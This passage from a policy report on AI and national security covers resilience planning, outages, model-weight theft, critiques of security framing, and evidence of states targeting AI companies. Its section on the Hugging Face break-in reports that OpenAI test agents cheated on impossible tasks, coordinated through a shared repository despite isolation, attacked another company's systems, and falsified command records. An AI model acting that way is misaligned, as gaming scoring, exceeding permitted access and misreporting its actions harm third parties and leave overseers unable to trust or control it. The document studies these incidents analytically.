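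Jackson also thinks a country can gain an advantage over its rivals by handling such accidents well. A country that is first to build the most advanced system, which public debate treats as the finish line, only begins to collect the benefits at that point, and it has to subtract the cost of whatever goes wrong. In Jackson's example, a runner-up that starts later but has 5% lower costs eventually overtakes the leader.

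This matters more when accidents cost more relative to AI's benefits. Suppose AI brings each of two countries benefits of 100 a year, and the leader starts five years early. If accidents cost the leader 95 a year and the runner-up 5% less, the leader nets 5 a year and the runner-up 9.75. The runner-up makes up the leader's 25-point head start in a little over five years. If accidents cost the leader only 10 a year, the same 5% saving is worth half a point, and catching up takes 900 years. Jackson accepts that resilience is less critical where AI does much more good than harm, and says that the costs of incidents so far have been relatively modest. The competitive argument therefore depends on those costs growing, though a hospital has its own reasons to prepare for a failure regardless of how its country compares with rivals.

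### How to keep a country running

Estonia has had longer than most countries to think about how to absorb attacks. It suffered a national-scale cyberattack in 2007 and has since faced sustained campaigns by a far larger adversary. The 2026 doctrine, written by ten officials, company staff and academics, is meant to make incidents "non-decisive", since some attacks are expected to get through. It mainly covers attacks that use AI against a whole digital state, but its method also suits a state that depends on AI systems.

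They would first have the government identify the "minimum viable state", meaning the functions whose loss would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten things such as life, public order or financial settlement. Examples are the population register, emergency lines and the central bank's payment system. A service that can run in some acceptable reduced form doesn't qualify, however important it is politically. Taxes, customs and ports go into a second tier that can run badly for hours or days, and the wider economy gets a basic minimum of security. On this test, an AI system that routes emergency calls would probably need the highest protection, while one that answers tax questions would not.

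Each function in the top tier needs a fallback. In 2017, Estonian authorities suspended the certificates on some 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in the cards' chips. According to Raieste and colleagues, the country kept functioning because people had more than one way to prove their identity. Jackson wants infrastructure operators to keep manual or older methods even when these cost more, because an operator that has redesigned everything around AI will find a failure extremely difficult to repair.

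A fallback is little use if it depends on the same supplier as the system it replaces. Raieste and colleagues therefore want at least two means of authentication built on different technology, and a register of each vital function's dependencies, their suppliers and what would replace them if supply failed. For AI, such a register could reveal the shared models that ARI worries about.

Isolation keeps a failure from spreading. If a supplier accepts at most fifty orders an hour from any customer's agent, the confused purchasing agent does limited damage before somebody notices. Companies can also restrict which systems an agent may reach and keep a switch to stop it. Jackson would like data-centre operators to be able to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else, but at present it is hard to pick out one customer's activity from the rest.

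Staff then have to practise running the fallbacks. Raieste and colleagues call a fallback that nobody has run "a hope", and want the state to rehearse each one on a published schedule. A regulator could also order an unsafe service to switch to its fallback, as an aviation authority grounds aircraft, and a court could quickly review the order.

Resilience can demand as much of the state as a security programme does. The Estonian proposal calls for compulsory controls and independent audits, rather than continuing to rely on operators of vital systems to certify themselves. Its "total cyber defence", modelled on the way Nordic countries plan for war, treats professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens as one national workforce. In this whole-of-nation defence, regulators and the operators of essential services would do much of the work that American proposals give to intelligence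 agencies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and no hostile state was involved. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group. Some agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

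The agents got in with a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's machines run their code, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. When Hugging Face went public on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had attacked it. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found during OpenAI's own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised then that its agents were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). It told the public the next day (Fortune, 2026).

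This case supports the general resilience view, since Hugging Face recovered without knowing who the attacker was. An intelligence agency that watched foreign spies would have had little to warn the company about.

The incident also showed why a defender might want more than one supplier. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Its staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, according to The Stack. They ran it on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A ban on Chinese models would have removed this option, though another open-weight model might have worked too. Running the model in-house kept the attack data and credentials inside the company, but it wouldn't have protected against a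 backdoor in the model itself.

A state might have been harder to stop. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators didn't know. Traffic on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. Hugging Face may therefore never have had to expel an attacker that kept coming back.

Hugging Face also could not prevent a repeat by itself. It could fix the vulnerability in its own systems, but only OpenAI could change how OpenAI ran its tests, and to do that it had to know what caused the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to be able to rerun the models, read complete records and interview staff. Investigating is difficult even with good access. Some of OpenAI's agents had learned to make their records show a different command from the one they ran, and METR found small-scale falsification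 of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### The outages of November 2026

The failures of November 2026 affected far more people, and AI systems had little direct part in them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that grounded flights nationwide. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that cybercriminals or other hostile actors had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the source.

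The grounding is the most useful of these cases for judging resilience. According to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, connections became unstable on the afternoon of 13 November at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Nearly 10,000 flights were cancelled, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and had set off a flood of messages.

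The FAA had backup lines, but controllers reported trouble on those too (Funk, 2026, *FAA leader to face Congress*). If two lines are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If one fault always takes out both, they will be down together for more than three and a half days a year.

The routers also complicate the advice to vary suppliers. The problem was an incompatibility between two kinds of equipment that had to work together, which L3Harris had not found despite years of testing. Varying suppliers is safer across two separate networks, either of which can do the job alone, than within one network.

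A security update may have caused the NSA to lose an internal network for classified information. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards and that this had happened at the NSA. Senator Mark Warner, whom Grantham-Philips and colleagues also quote, thought the disruptions were probably side effects of efforts to make systems safer. An agency that patches in a hurry needs a tested way to restore the old version, whether or not an enemy is ready to exploit the flaw.

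The cause made little difference to passengers and bank customers while they waited, but it mattered more to officials, who might have considered retaliating against a foreign state for a router fault. In the same month, somebody did breach an unclassified CIA system. A person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that the agency had resolved the problem, but it was not clear who was responsible or what information the intruder had compromised.

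### Stolen weights stay stolen

Hugging Face could cancel a stolen credential because a credential works only as long as the system accepts it, but nobody can cancel a stolen copy of a model's weights. The theft causes no outage for the owner to recover from, and the thief can use the copy indefinitely.

| Measure | Model stops working | Someone corrupts the model | Someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
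| Fallback | Keeps the service going | Helps once staff notice | No help |
| Varied suppliers | Helps if they fail independently | Gives a second answer to compare | No help |
| Isolation | Keeps the failure from spreading | Limits the damage | May prevent the copying, but can't reverse it |
| Rehearsed recovery | Shortens the outage | Restores a clean version, if one exists | No help |

Some preparations for an outage make theft easier. A developer that keeps a spare copy of its weights in a second data centre can keep operating after a fire in the first, but a thief has two places to try. If each site has an independent 2% yearly chance of theft, the chance that the weights are stolen in a given year rises from 2% to almost 4%.

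Raieste and colleagues are less worried about this, because they think the strategic asset is "not the model itself" but the systems a state builds around it. This view makes sense for a country that mostly buys its models from abroad and mainly needs them to keep working. It is less convincing for the United States, whose companies own many of the models a foreign state would want.

Jackson's reasoning also gives a leading country a reason to guard its model weights. In the example of the two countries, the more resilient runner-up needs about five years to make up a five-year head start. If it stole the leader's model and cut the head start to one year, it would need only about one year. It would also avoid much of the development cost, which Jackson counts as an advantage of coming second.

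Resilience can still reduce some of the harm that a thief does with a stolen model. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recommends measures that discourage harmful use, block the attack or compensate the victims. For fraudulent emails, these could be visible law enforcement, better spam filters and insurance. Such measures would help if a criminal used the stolen model to write the emails, but not if a foreign laboratory used it for its own research.

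## The case against a national security framing

A government can pay for better locks on data centres, or order hospitals to keep a manual fallback, without calling AI a matter of national security. Some critics think it should avoid the phrase because the framing itself does harm. They object that it rushes insecure AI into the armed forces, helps companies escape regulation, and draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions. Planners who want government-led defence have an answer to each objection, though some answers are better than others.

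### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitisation theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, explains how a description could have such effects. First, a speaker with some authority says that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, usually the state. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the speaker can take measures that the audience would not normally allow, such as making secret rules or using special powers.

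Suppose a minister tells parliament that foreign spies could end the country's independence by copying model weights. The warning has no effect unless members accept it. If they do, they might let the government vet every engineer at an AI company and keep the results secret, which they would never allow to protect a carmaker's designs.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that persuading an audience to accept exceptional measures against a threat doesn't show that the threat is real. The threat may still be real, though. British ministers who warned of invasion in 1940 also persuaded an audience to accept exceptional measures, and they had good reason to. Whether states attack AI systems and how much a theft would cost are questions about spies, models and money, and studying speeches can't settle them.

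Much of the American policy described so far isn't exceptional in this sense. In NSM-25, President Biden mostly told departments to look for weak points in the AI supply chain, which is ordinary administration. Arnold's proposal to make the most dangerous models state secrets would be exceptional.

Later scholars added a milder version, in which the speaker describes a risk instead of a threat. A threat usually comes from a named enemy and justifies secrecy and wide discretion. A risk is a condition that might lead to harm, and it calls for precautions such as safety margins. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and two news outlets, labelling passages by theme and counting how often themes appeared together. The "regulation" label coincided with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" only once. "Militarisation" coincided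 with "adversary" 18 times. They had used the risk label more than four times as often as the adversary label, but if that alone explained the gap, "adversary" would have coincided with "regulation" about 15 times.

They conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk, because this makes policy more lasting and cooperative. The counts better support the narrower claim that people who write about adversaries seldom discuss regulation at the same time.

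### Insecure AI in the armed forces

The first objection is that the framing harms national security. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, published this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). The paper argues that talk of an arms race with China leads officials to accept AI systems that military standards would normally rule out. Adversaries can then exploit the weaknesses in those systems.

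Khlaaf and Myers West's argument depends on the difference between risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society or a person will put up with, and a risk threshold, which is the level above which somebody has to act. The threshold should follow from the tolerance, so engineers can't work it out by themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West take this idea from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate the risks and society should decide which ones are acceptable.

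Starr did this work during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why a race with China should excuse lower standards. The precedent applies better to nuclear power stations than to nuclear weapons, since the US government tested bombs in the open air until 1963 without asking people downwind how much risk they would tolerate.

Engineers can express a threshold as a safety integrity level. At the lowest level, a system may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail at most once in 10,000. In an invented example, a drone's software mistakes one bus in 200 for a military truck. That failure rate of 0.5% would satisfy the second-lowest of the four levels. If an enemy then finds a paint pattern that fools the software 60% of the time, the system doesn't meet even the lowest level for painted vehicles. A threshold for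 military AI therefore has to cover inputs that an attacker has chosen, and engineers can learn little about those from a test on ordinary pictures.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using established terms for weaker tests. Traditionally, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It shows that the system meets a target set beforehand. Google DeepMind's framework for frontier models instead uses safety cases to help set the target. In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but AI developers often use the term for coaxing a model into harmful replies. An officer who has to approve a system may see these terms and assume that it has undergone the traditional tests.

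Critics also object to general scores of a model's ability. An aviation authority certifies a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of how well it would choose targets.

The armed forces also inherit weaknesses from the commercial models they adopt. If the public and the military use versions of the same model, an attacker who corrupts its training data may affect both. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate such models for defence. It ended up creating a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

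A planner could accept nearly all of this and still keep the national security framing. If weaknesses in AI systems threaten the state, that is a reason to test the systems rigorously, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted, and to keep weak ones out of service. On this view, the problem is the idea of a race, which is separate from defending AI systems.

Planners can add that waiting has disadvantages. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades. They wrote in April 2025, when they could still question how useful the models would be to a military. Models have become far more capable since then, so an army that goes without them gives up more. But this argument is weaker where standards already exist, as they do for much military equipment, because officials could apply those standards now.

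The objection therefore counts mainly against a misuse of the framing, although officials make the two ideas hard to separate. In NSPM-11, President Trump told the security agencies both to adopt AI faster and to guard frontier models. But one part of the objection does count against the framing itself. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that military classification now adds to the secrecy of AI companies, so outsiders can't check the model or how it is used. A national security framing brings secrecy, which can hide a bad test result from the people who would have objected.

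### A way around regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, is more concerned with who gains from the language of security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to beat its rivals to the most advanced AI. Its rivals reason the same way, and every country ends up less protected.

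Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true: the lead gained by going faster lasts, regulation slows companies down substantially, and a faster country is a safer one. Abiri rejects all three. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a short advantage. A short advantage could still matter a lot if the leading models speed up AI research itself. On the second, Abiri says that good rules can encourage innovation by reducing uncertainty, but acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental rules. Findings about makers of cars and power stations may not apply to companies that release a new model every few months.

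Abiri rejects the third claim by pointing to disinformation, biological weapons and AI that humans can't control. These are dangers from AI, and they provide little evidence about whether deregulation makes AI systems easier to steal or corrupt. It might, if the rules a government drops include security rules.

The evidence that companies use the framing to avoid regulation comes largely from the advice they gave the White House in March 2025 for its AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said state rules could weaken competitiveness and national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, in favour of a national framework "focused on protecting national security". Anthropic wanted the government to remove regulatory barriers to the rapid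 deployment of AI. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Abiri traces the tactic to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

These documents show what the companies asked for and how they justified it, but not that the companies were insincere, since a company can believe in a threat that also suits it. The companies didn't ask only for freedom, as Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models and to share classified intelligence about threats.

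Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where the government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI before issuing them in July 2023. It kept strict content rules and compulsory security assessments, so this was at most a partial sacrifice. Abiri concedes that the evidence from China is more circumstantial, because officials there don't debate such decisions in public.

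The planners reply that their argument supports regulation, since anyone who thinks companies underinvest in security has little reason to rely on voluntary promises. Heiding and Inglis want binding controls on frontier laboratories. British ministers have also used the framing to propose new duties. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they said they would consider how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported, and would explore stronger legal protection for essential services against AI that escapes human control. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers they should "not release the system" if they can't adequately control its risks. The government was still only exploring these measures in October 2026, so they show that the framing can support regulation, but not that it has produced any.

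Abiri also accepts that AI raises real national security problems and wants stronger regulation to address them, so the deregulation objection is to a misuse of the framing. The misuse can be hard to spot because, as Google's request shows, a company may welcome one federal rule about security as a replacement for many state rules about other things. One test is whether the exemption a company wants would make any AI system harder to steal, corrupt or disable, which an exemption from a state law on biased hiring software would not do.

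### How Britain's safety institute became a security institute

The objection about crowding out rests on the difference between safety and security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that safety covers harm of any kind, including harm from a faulty product, while security usually implies an adversary. If a council's software wrongly flags people from one neighbourhood as likely benefit cheats, it harms them without any adversary being involved, so an agency that looks only for adversaries will miss it.

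The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate frontier models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Almost all of this concerns attacks carried out with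 AI. Defending AI systems themselves is more the job of the National Cyber Security Centre, which the institute was also to work with.

In securitisation theory's terms, the move was mild, since a new name and a new team are hardly exceptional measures. Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presented the risks of AI mainly as an obstacle to growth. Critics nevertheless thought the change had narrowed what the institute would look at.

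Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of data and AI, agreed that dealing with national security risks is "an essential duty of any government". But Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's work, with no clear plan for dealing with it elsewhere. He also warned that, after scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, neglecting the problem could turn the public against AI, which the government wanted people to adopt. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact feared that decisions about training data would fall to the largest internet platforms.

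AI Now's worry was instead the same as the first objection, that a security institute would be bad at security. Khlaaf (2025) gave a qualified welcome to the prospect of the institute examining the use of frontier AI in defence, but warned that "under the banner of security" it might check systems superficially and clear them before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted the evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The press release that announced the institute's new name had also announced a government agreement with Anthropic, mainly about public services and economic growth.

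The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security", and Kyle said that its work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better described priorities the team had always had, and that the department dealt with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that the institute would still study risks arising from the models themselves.

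These statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise, although Sunak was describing the institute's remit and Hogarth was describing the work its staff had done. The Independent reported that the remit in February 2025 still included AI's wider effects on society. If the institute had never done much about bias, the renaming mainly withdrew a promise to work on it rather than ending existing work.

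Later evidence is mixed. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, closer to the centre of government. Its website still says that governments should help to make AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and features a large study of how AI models persuade people, so its work is not confined to espionage and crime. But persuasion is a different subject from bias, which Birtwistle expected the institute to drop.

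Kyle's reply amounts to a division of labour, which is reasonable in principle as long as somebody does each part. He named a programme for the work on bias but gave no figures for its staff or budget, so Parliament could not tell from the statement whether the programme was adequate.

This objection counts against the framing itself more than the other two do. Someone who calls a problem a threat to the state is asking for it to take priority, and under a fixed budget other work then has to wait. Planners can limit the damage by applying the framing only to particular systems, such as the weights of a frontier model, and by protecting the budget for other work, but they have to do both deliberately.

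### The same words in three jurisdictions

The Center for AI Policy notes that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so Kyle's renaming would be hard to translate. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, January 2026) examines what such words mean in official documents from the European Union, the United States and China. The documents date from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

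They turned each set of documents into a network of terms. A computer slid a window 15 words long through the text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. Common words often meet by accident, so the study used a score that corrects for this, called normalised pointwise mutual information. For two terms x and y it is

log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y),

where p is the share of windows containing a term, or both terms. The score is 0 if the terms meet only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together. Suppose "safety" is in 10% of the windows, "health" is in 5%, and both are in 2%. By chance they would share only 0.5%, so they meet four times as often as expected, and the score is about 0.35.

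Guo and Zhang then looked for the term linked to the most others, which they took to be what a government thinks it is governing. They also looked for the term most strongly linked to other well-linked terms, which they took to indicate how the government governs.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High-risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Term best linked to other well-linked terms | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
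| Closest term to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

In Guo and Zhang's reading, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before anyone can sell it. The United States treats it as a system that may fail, and leaves each sector, such as education or finance, to manage the failures. China treats it as a service whose output must not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability." Officials from all three can understand one another perfectly well and sign a statement about AI safety, but still regulate different things at home.

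Some of these results rest on more text than others. In the EU documents, "health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety". In the American documents, "robustness" and the second-ranked word, "reliability", each appear in only 15 windows, which is what a single use of a word produces when a 15-word window slides past it. There is therefore very little textual evidence that Americans understand AI safety as an engineering property. The kind of document also affects which words appear. The AI Act is a law about putting products on the market, so it is bound to mention conformity assessment, whereas an executive order instructs departments and is likely to name the sectors they oversee.

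Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy documents may differ from what officials do, that the documents' language may change, and that their three jurisdictions leave out much of the world. American policy changed during the period they studied, when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. They also assume that all three governments have securitised AI, and don't test whether any audience accepted the claim of an existential threat.

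Even with those weaknesses, the comparison gives planners some support. Three governments spoke of the dangers of AI but chose different measures: certificates, sector-by-sector management and control of content. If that is right, security language doesn't determine which measures follow, and a country's institutions strongly influence whether it leads to secrecy, deregulation or a stricter law. The Chinese documents are less reassuring about crowding out, because they use *anquan* for the reliability of a model, the security of the state and the stability of society. This makes it harder for an official to argue that a measure is good for one and bad for another.

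## How much evidence there is of states attacking AI systems

Capable states have good reasons to steal, corrupt or disable other countries' AI systems, but that doesn't show they have done it. Much of the cited evidence comes from experiments, which show that an attack is possible, or from break-ins by researchers and lone hackers, which show that a particular company's defences can fail. Some of it concerns attacks carried out with AI rather than on it. *America's Endangered AI*, for example, opens with a 2025 case in which Chinese operators used Anthropic's models to target around 30 organisations.

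Showing that a state attacks AI systems also requires attribution, which means establishing, with enough confidence to act, who carried out an attack. The confidence needed depends on the action. A company can change its locks on suspicion, while a jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

### The Google documents

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented theft of AI secrets, because prosecutors had to prove it at an 11-day trial. Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the chips in Google's AI data centres, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work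 as one supercomputer. A rival could use them to build a machine for training models, but would still have to do the training.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and started another company, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and prosecutors pointed to his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with two state-controlled entities. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

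Judge Vince Chhabria upheld only half of that verdict. In June he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "no indication" that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in the government.

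The acquittal also depended on timing. Ding had uploaded the documents by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies dated from that autumn. A prosecutor argued that Ding's later conduct showed his earlier intent, but Chhabria called this "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News. In his view, Ding had come to want to make money from the Chinese government by the end of 2023, which is different from having stolen on its behalf.

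Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding has appealed.

On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups. The sanctions law covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets, even if the theft didn't benefit a government. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) repeats the jury's finding that Ding spied for China, which the judge had overturned two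 months earlier.

The case shows that an insider stole AI secrets for a business in China. It no longer supports an FBI official's description of the verdict as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. An acquittal doesn't prove that no state was involved, and an intelligence analyst could reasonably remain suspicious.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On about 28 September 2026, somebody hid a small recorder behind the television in an executive conference room at OpenAI in San Francisco. Staff found it two days later. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security cameras had shown Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. The authorities arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded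 not guilty and has not yet stood trial.

Officials quickly described the arrest in national security terms. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said that protecting American AI was among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. But the only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and the complaint does not allege spying, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

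Prosecutors have offered some evidence of a Saudi connection. They say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom. He had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby for 12 October. Prosecutors also say the Saudi government originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military booked them another flight after the arrest. The defence replies that this man is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

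A foreign government might behave this way towards a spy or towards an engineer it hoped to hire. Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. On 24 November a judge released him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

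A bail ruling doesn't decide guilt, so the Saudi link is still possible but unproven. Even if prosecutors prove the charge, a recording of executives might reveal research plans and business deals but would not contain a model. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026).

In both cases the suspected beneficiary was at least partly a foreign technology venture. Governments in China and Saudi Arabia support many such ventures, so the legal distinction between stealing for a company and stealing for a state may matter less to the victim than to the court. But the distinction matters a good deal to anyone considering retaliation, because it is hard to deter a government from a theft it didn't order.

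### Copying a model by questioning it

The largest campaigns on record were distillation attacks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using its Claude models to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek.

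Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought access from resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the customers from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in Moonshot's case, a match with the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together so quickly.

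This attribution is fairly detailed, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records and used the episode to argue for the chip export controls it already favoured. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee the same month. The White House went further and accused China of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The evidence implicates companies, and nobody has published any showing that the Chinese government ordered the copying.

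It is also hard to tell from the volume of copied text whether the laboratories saved a few weeks of work or much more. If each reply averaged 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the 16 million replies would total 16 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 10 trillion or more that developers use to train large models. But developers use distilled answers mainly in the last stages of training, where a small number of good examples can improve a model considerably.

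### Getting into AI companies

A failed email campaign, described by the email-security firm Proofpoint in *Artificial Sweetener* in May 2024, is among the most direct public evidence of foreign hackers targeting an AI company. The hackers emailed fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation, and asked for help with an AI tool. The emails carried an attachment that would have installed a program letting an outsider control the recipient's computer.

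OpenAI later said that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected was based in China, had sent such emails to its staff. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations: an update* (October 2024), the company's defences stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes. Proofpoint thought the hackers wanted non-public information about generative AI, but could not link them to a particular state's objectives with high confidence. The case therefore supports the claim that a suspected Chinese group tried to spy on OpenAI, but it is not evidence that the group stole anything.

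Some hackers with no known links to any state have got further. In early 2023 an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual. The *New York Times* revealed the break-in more than a year later.

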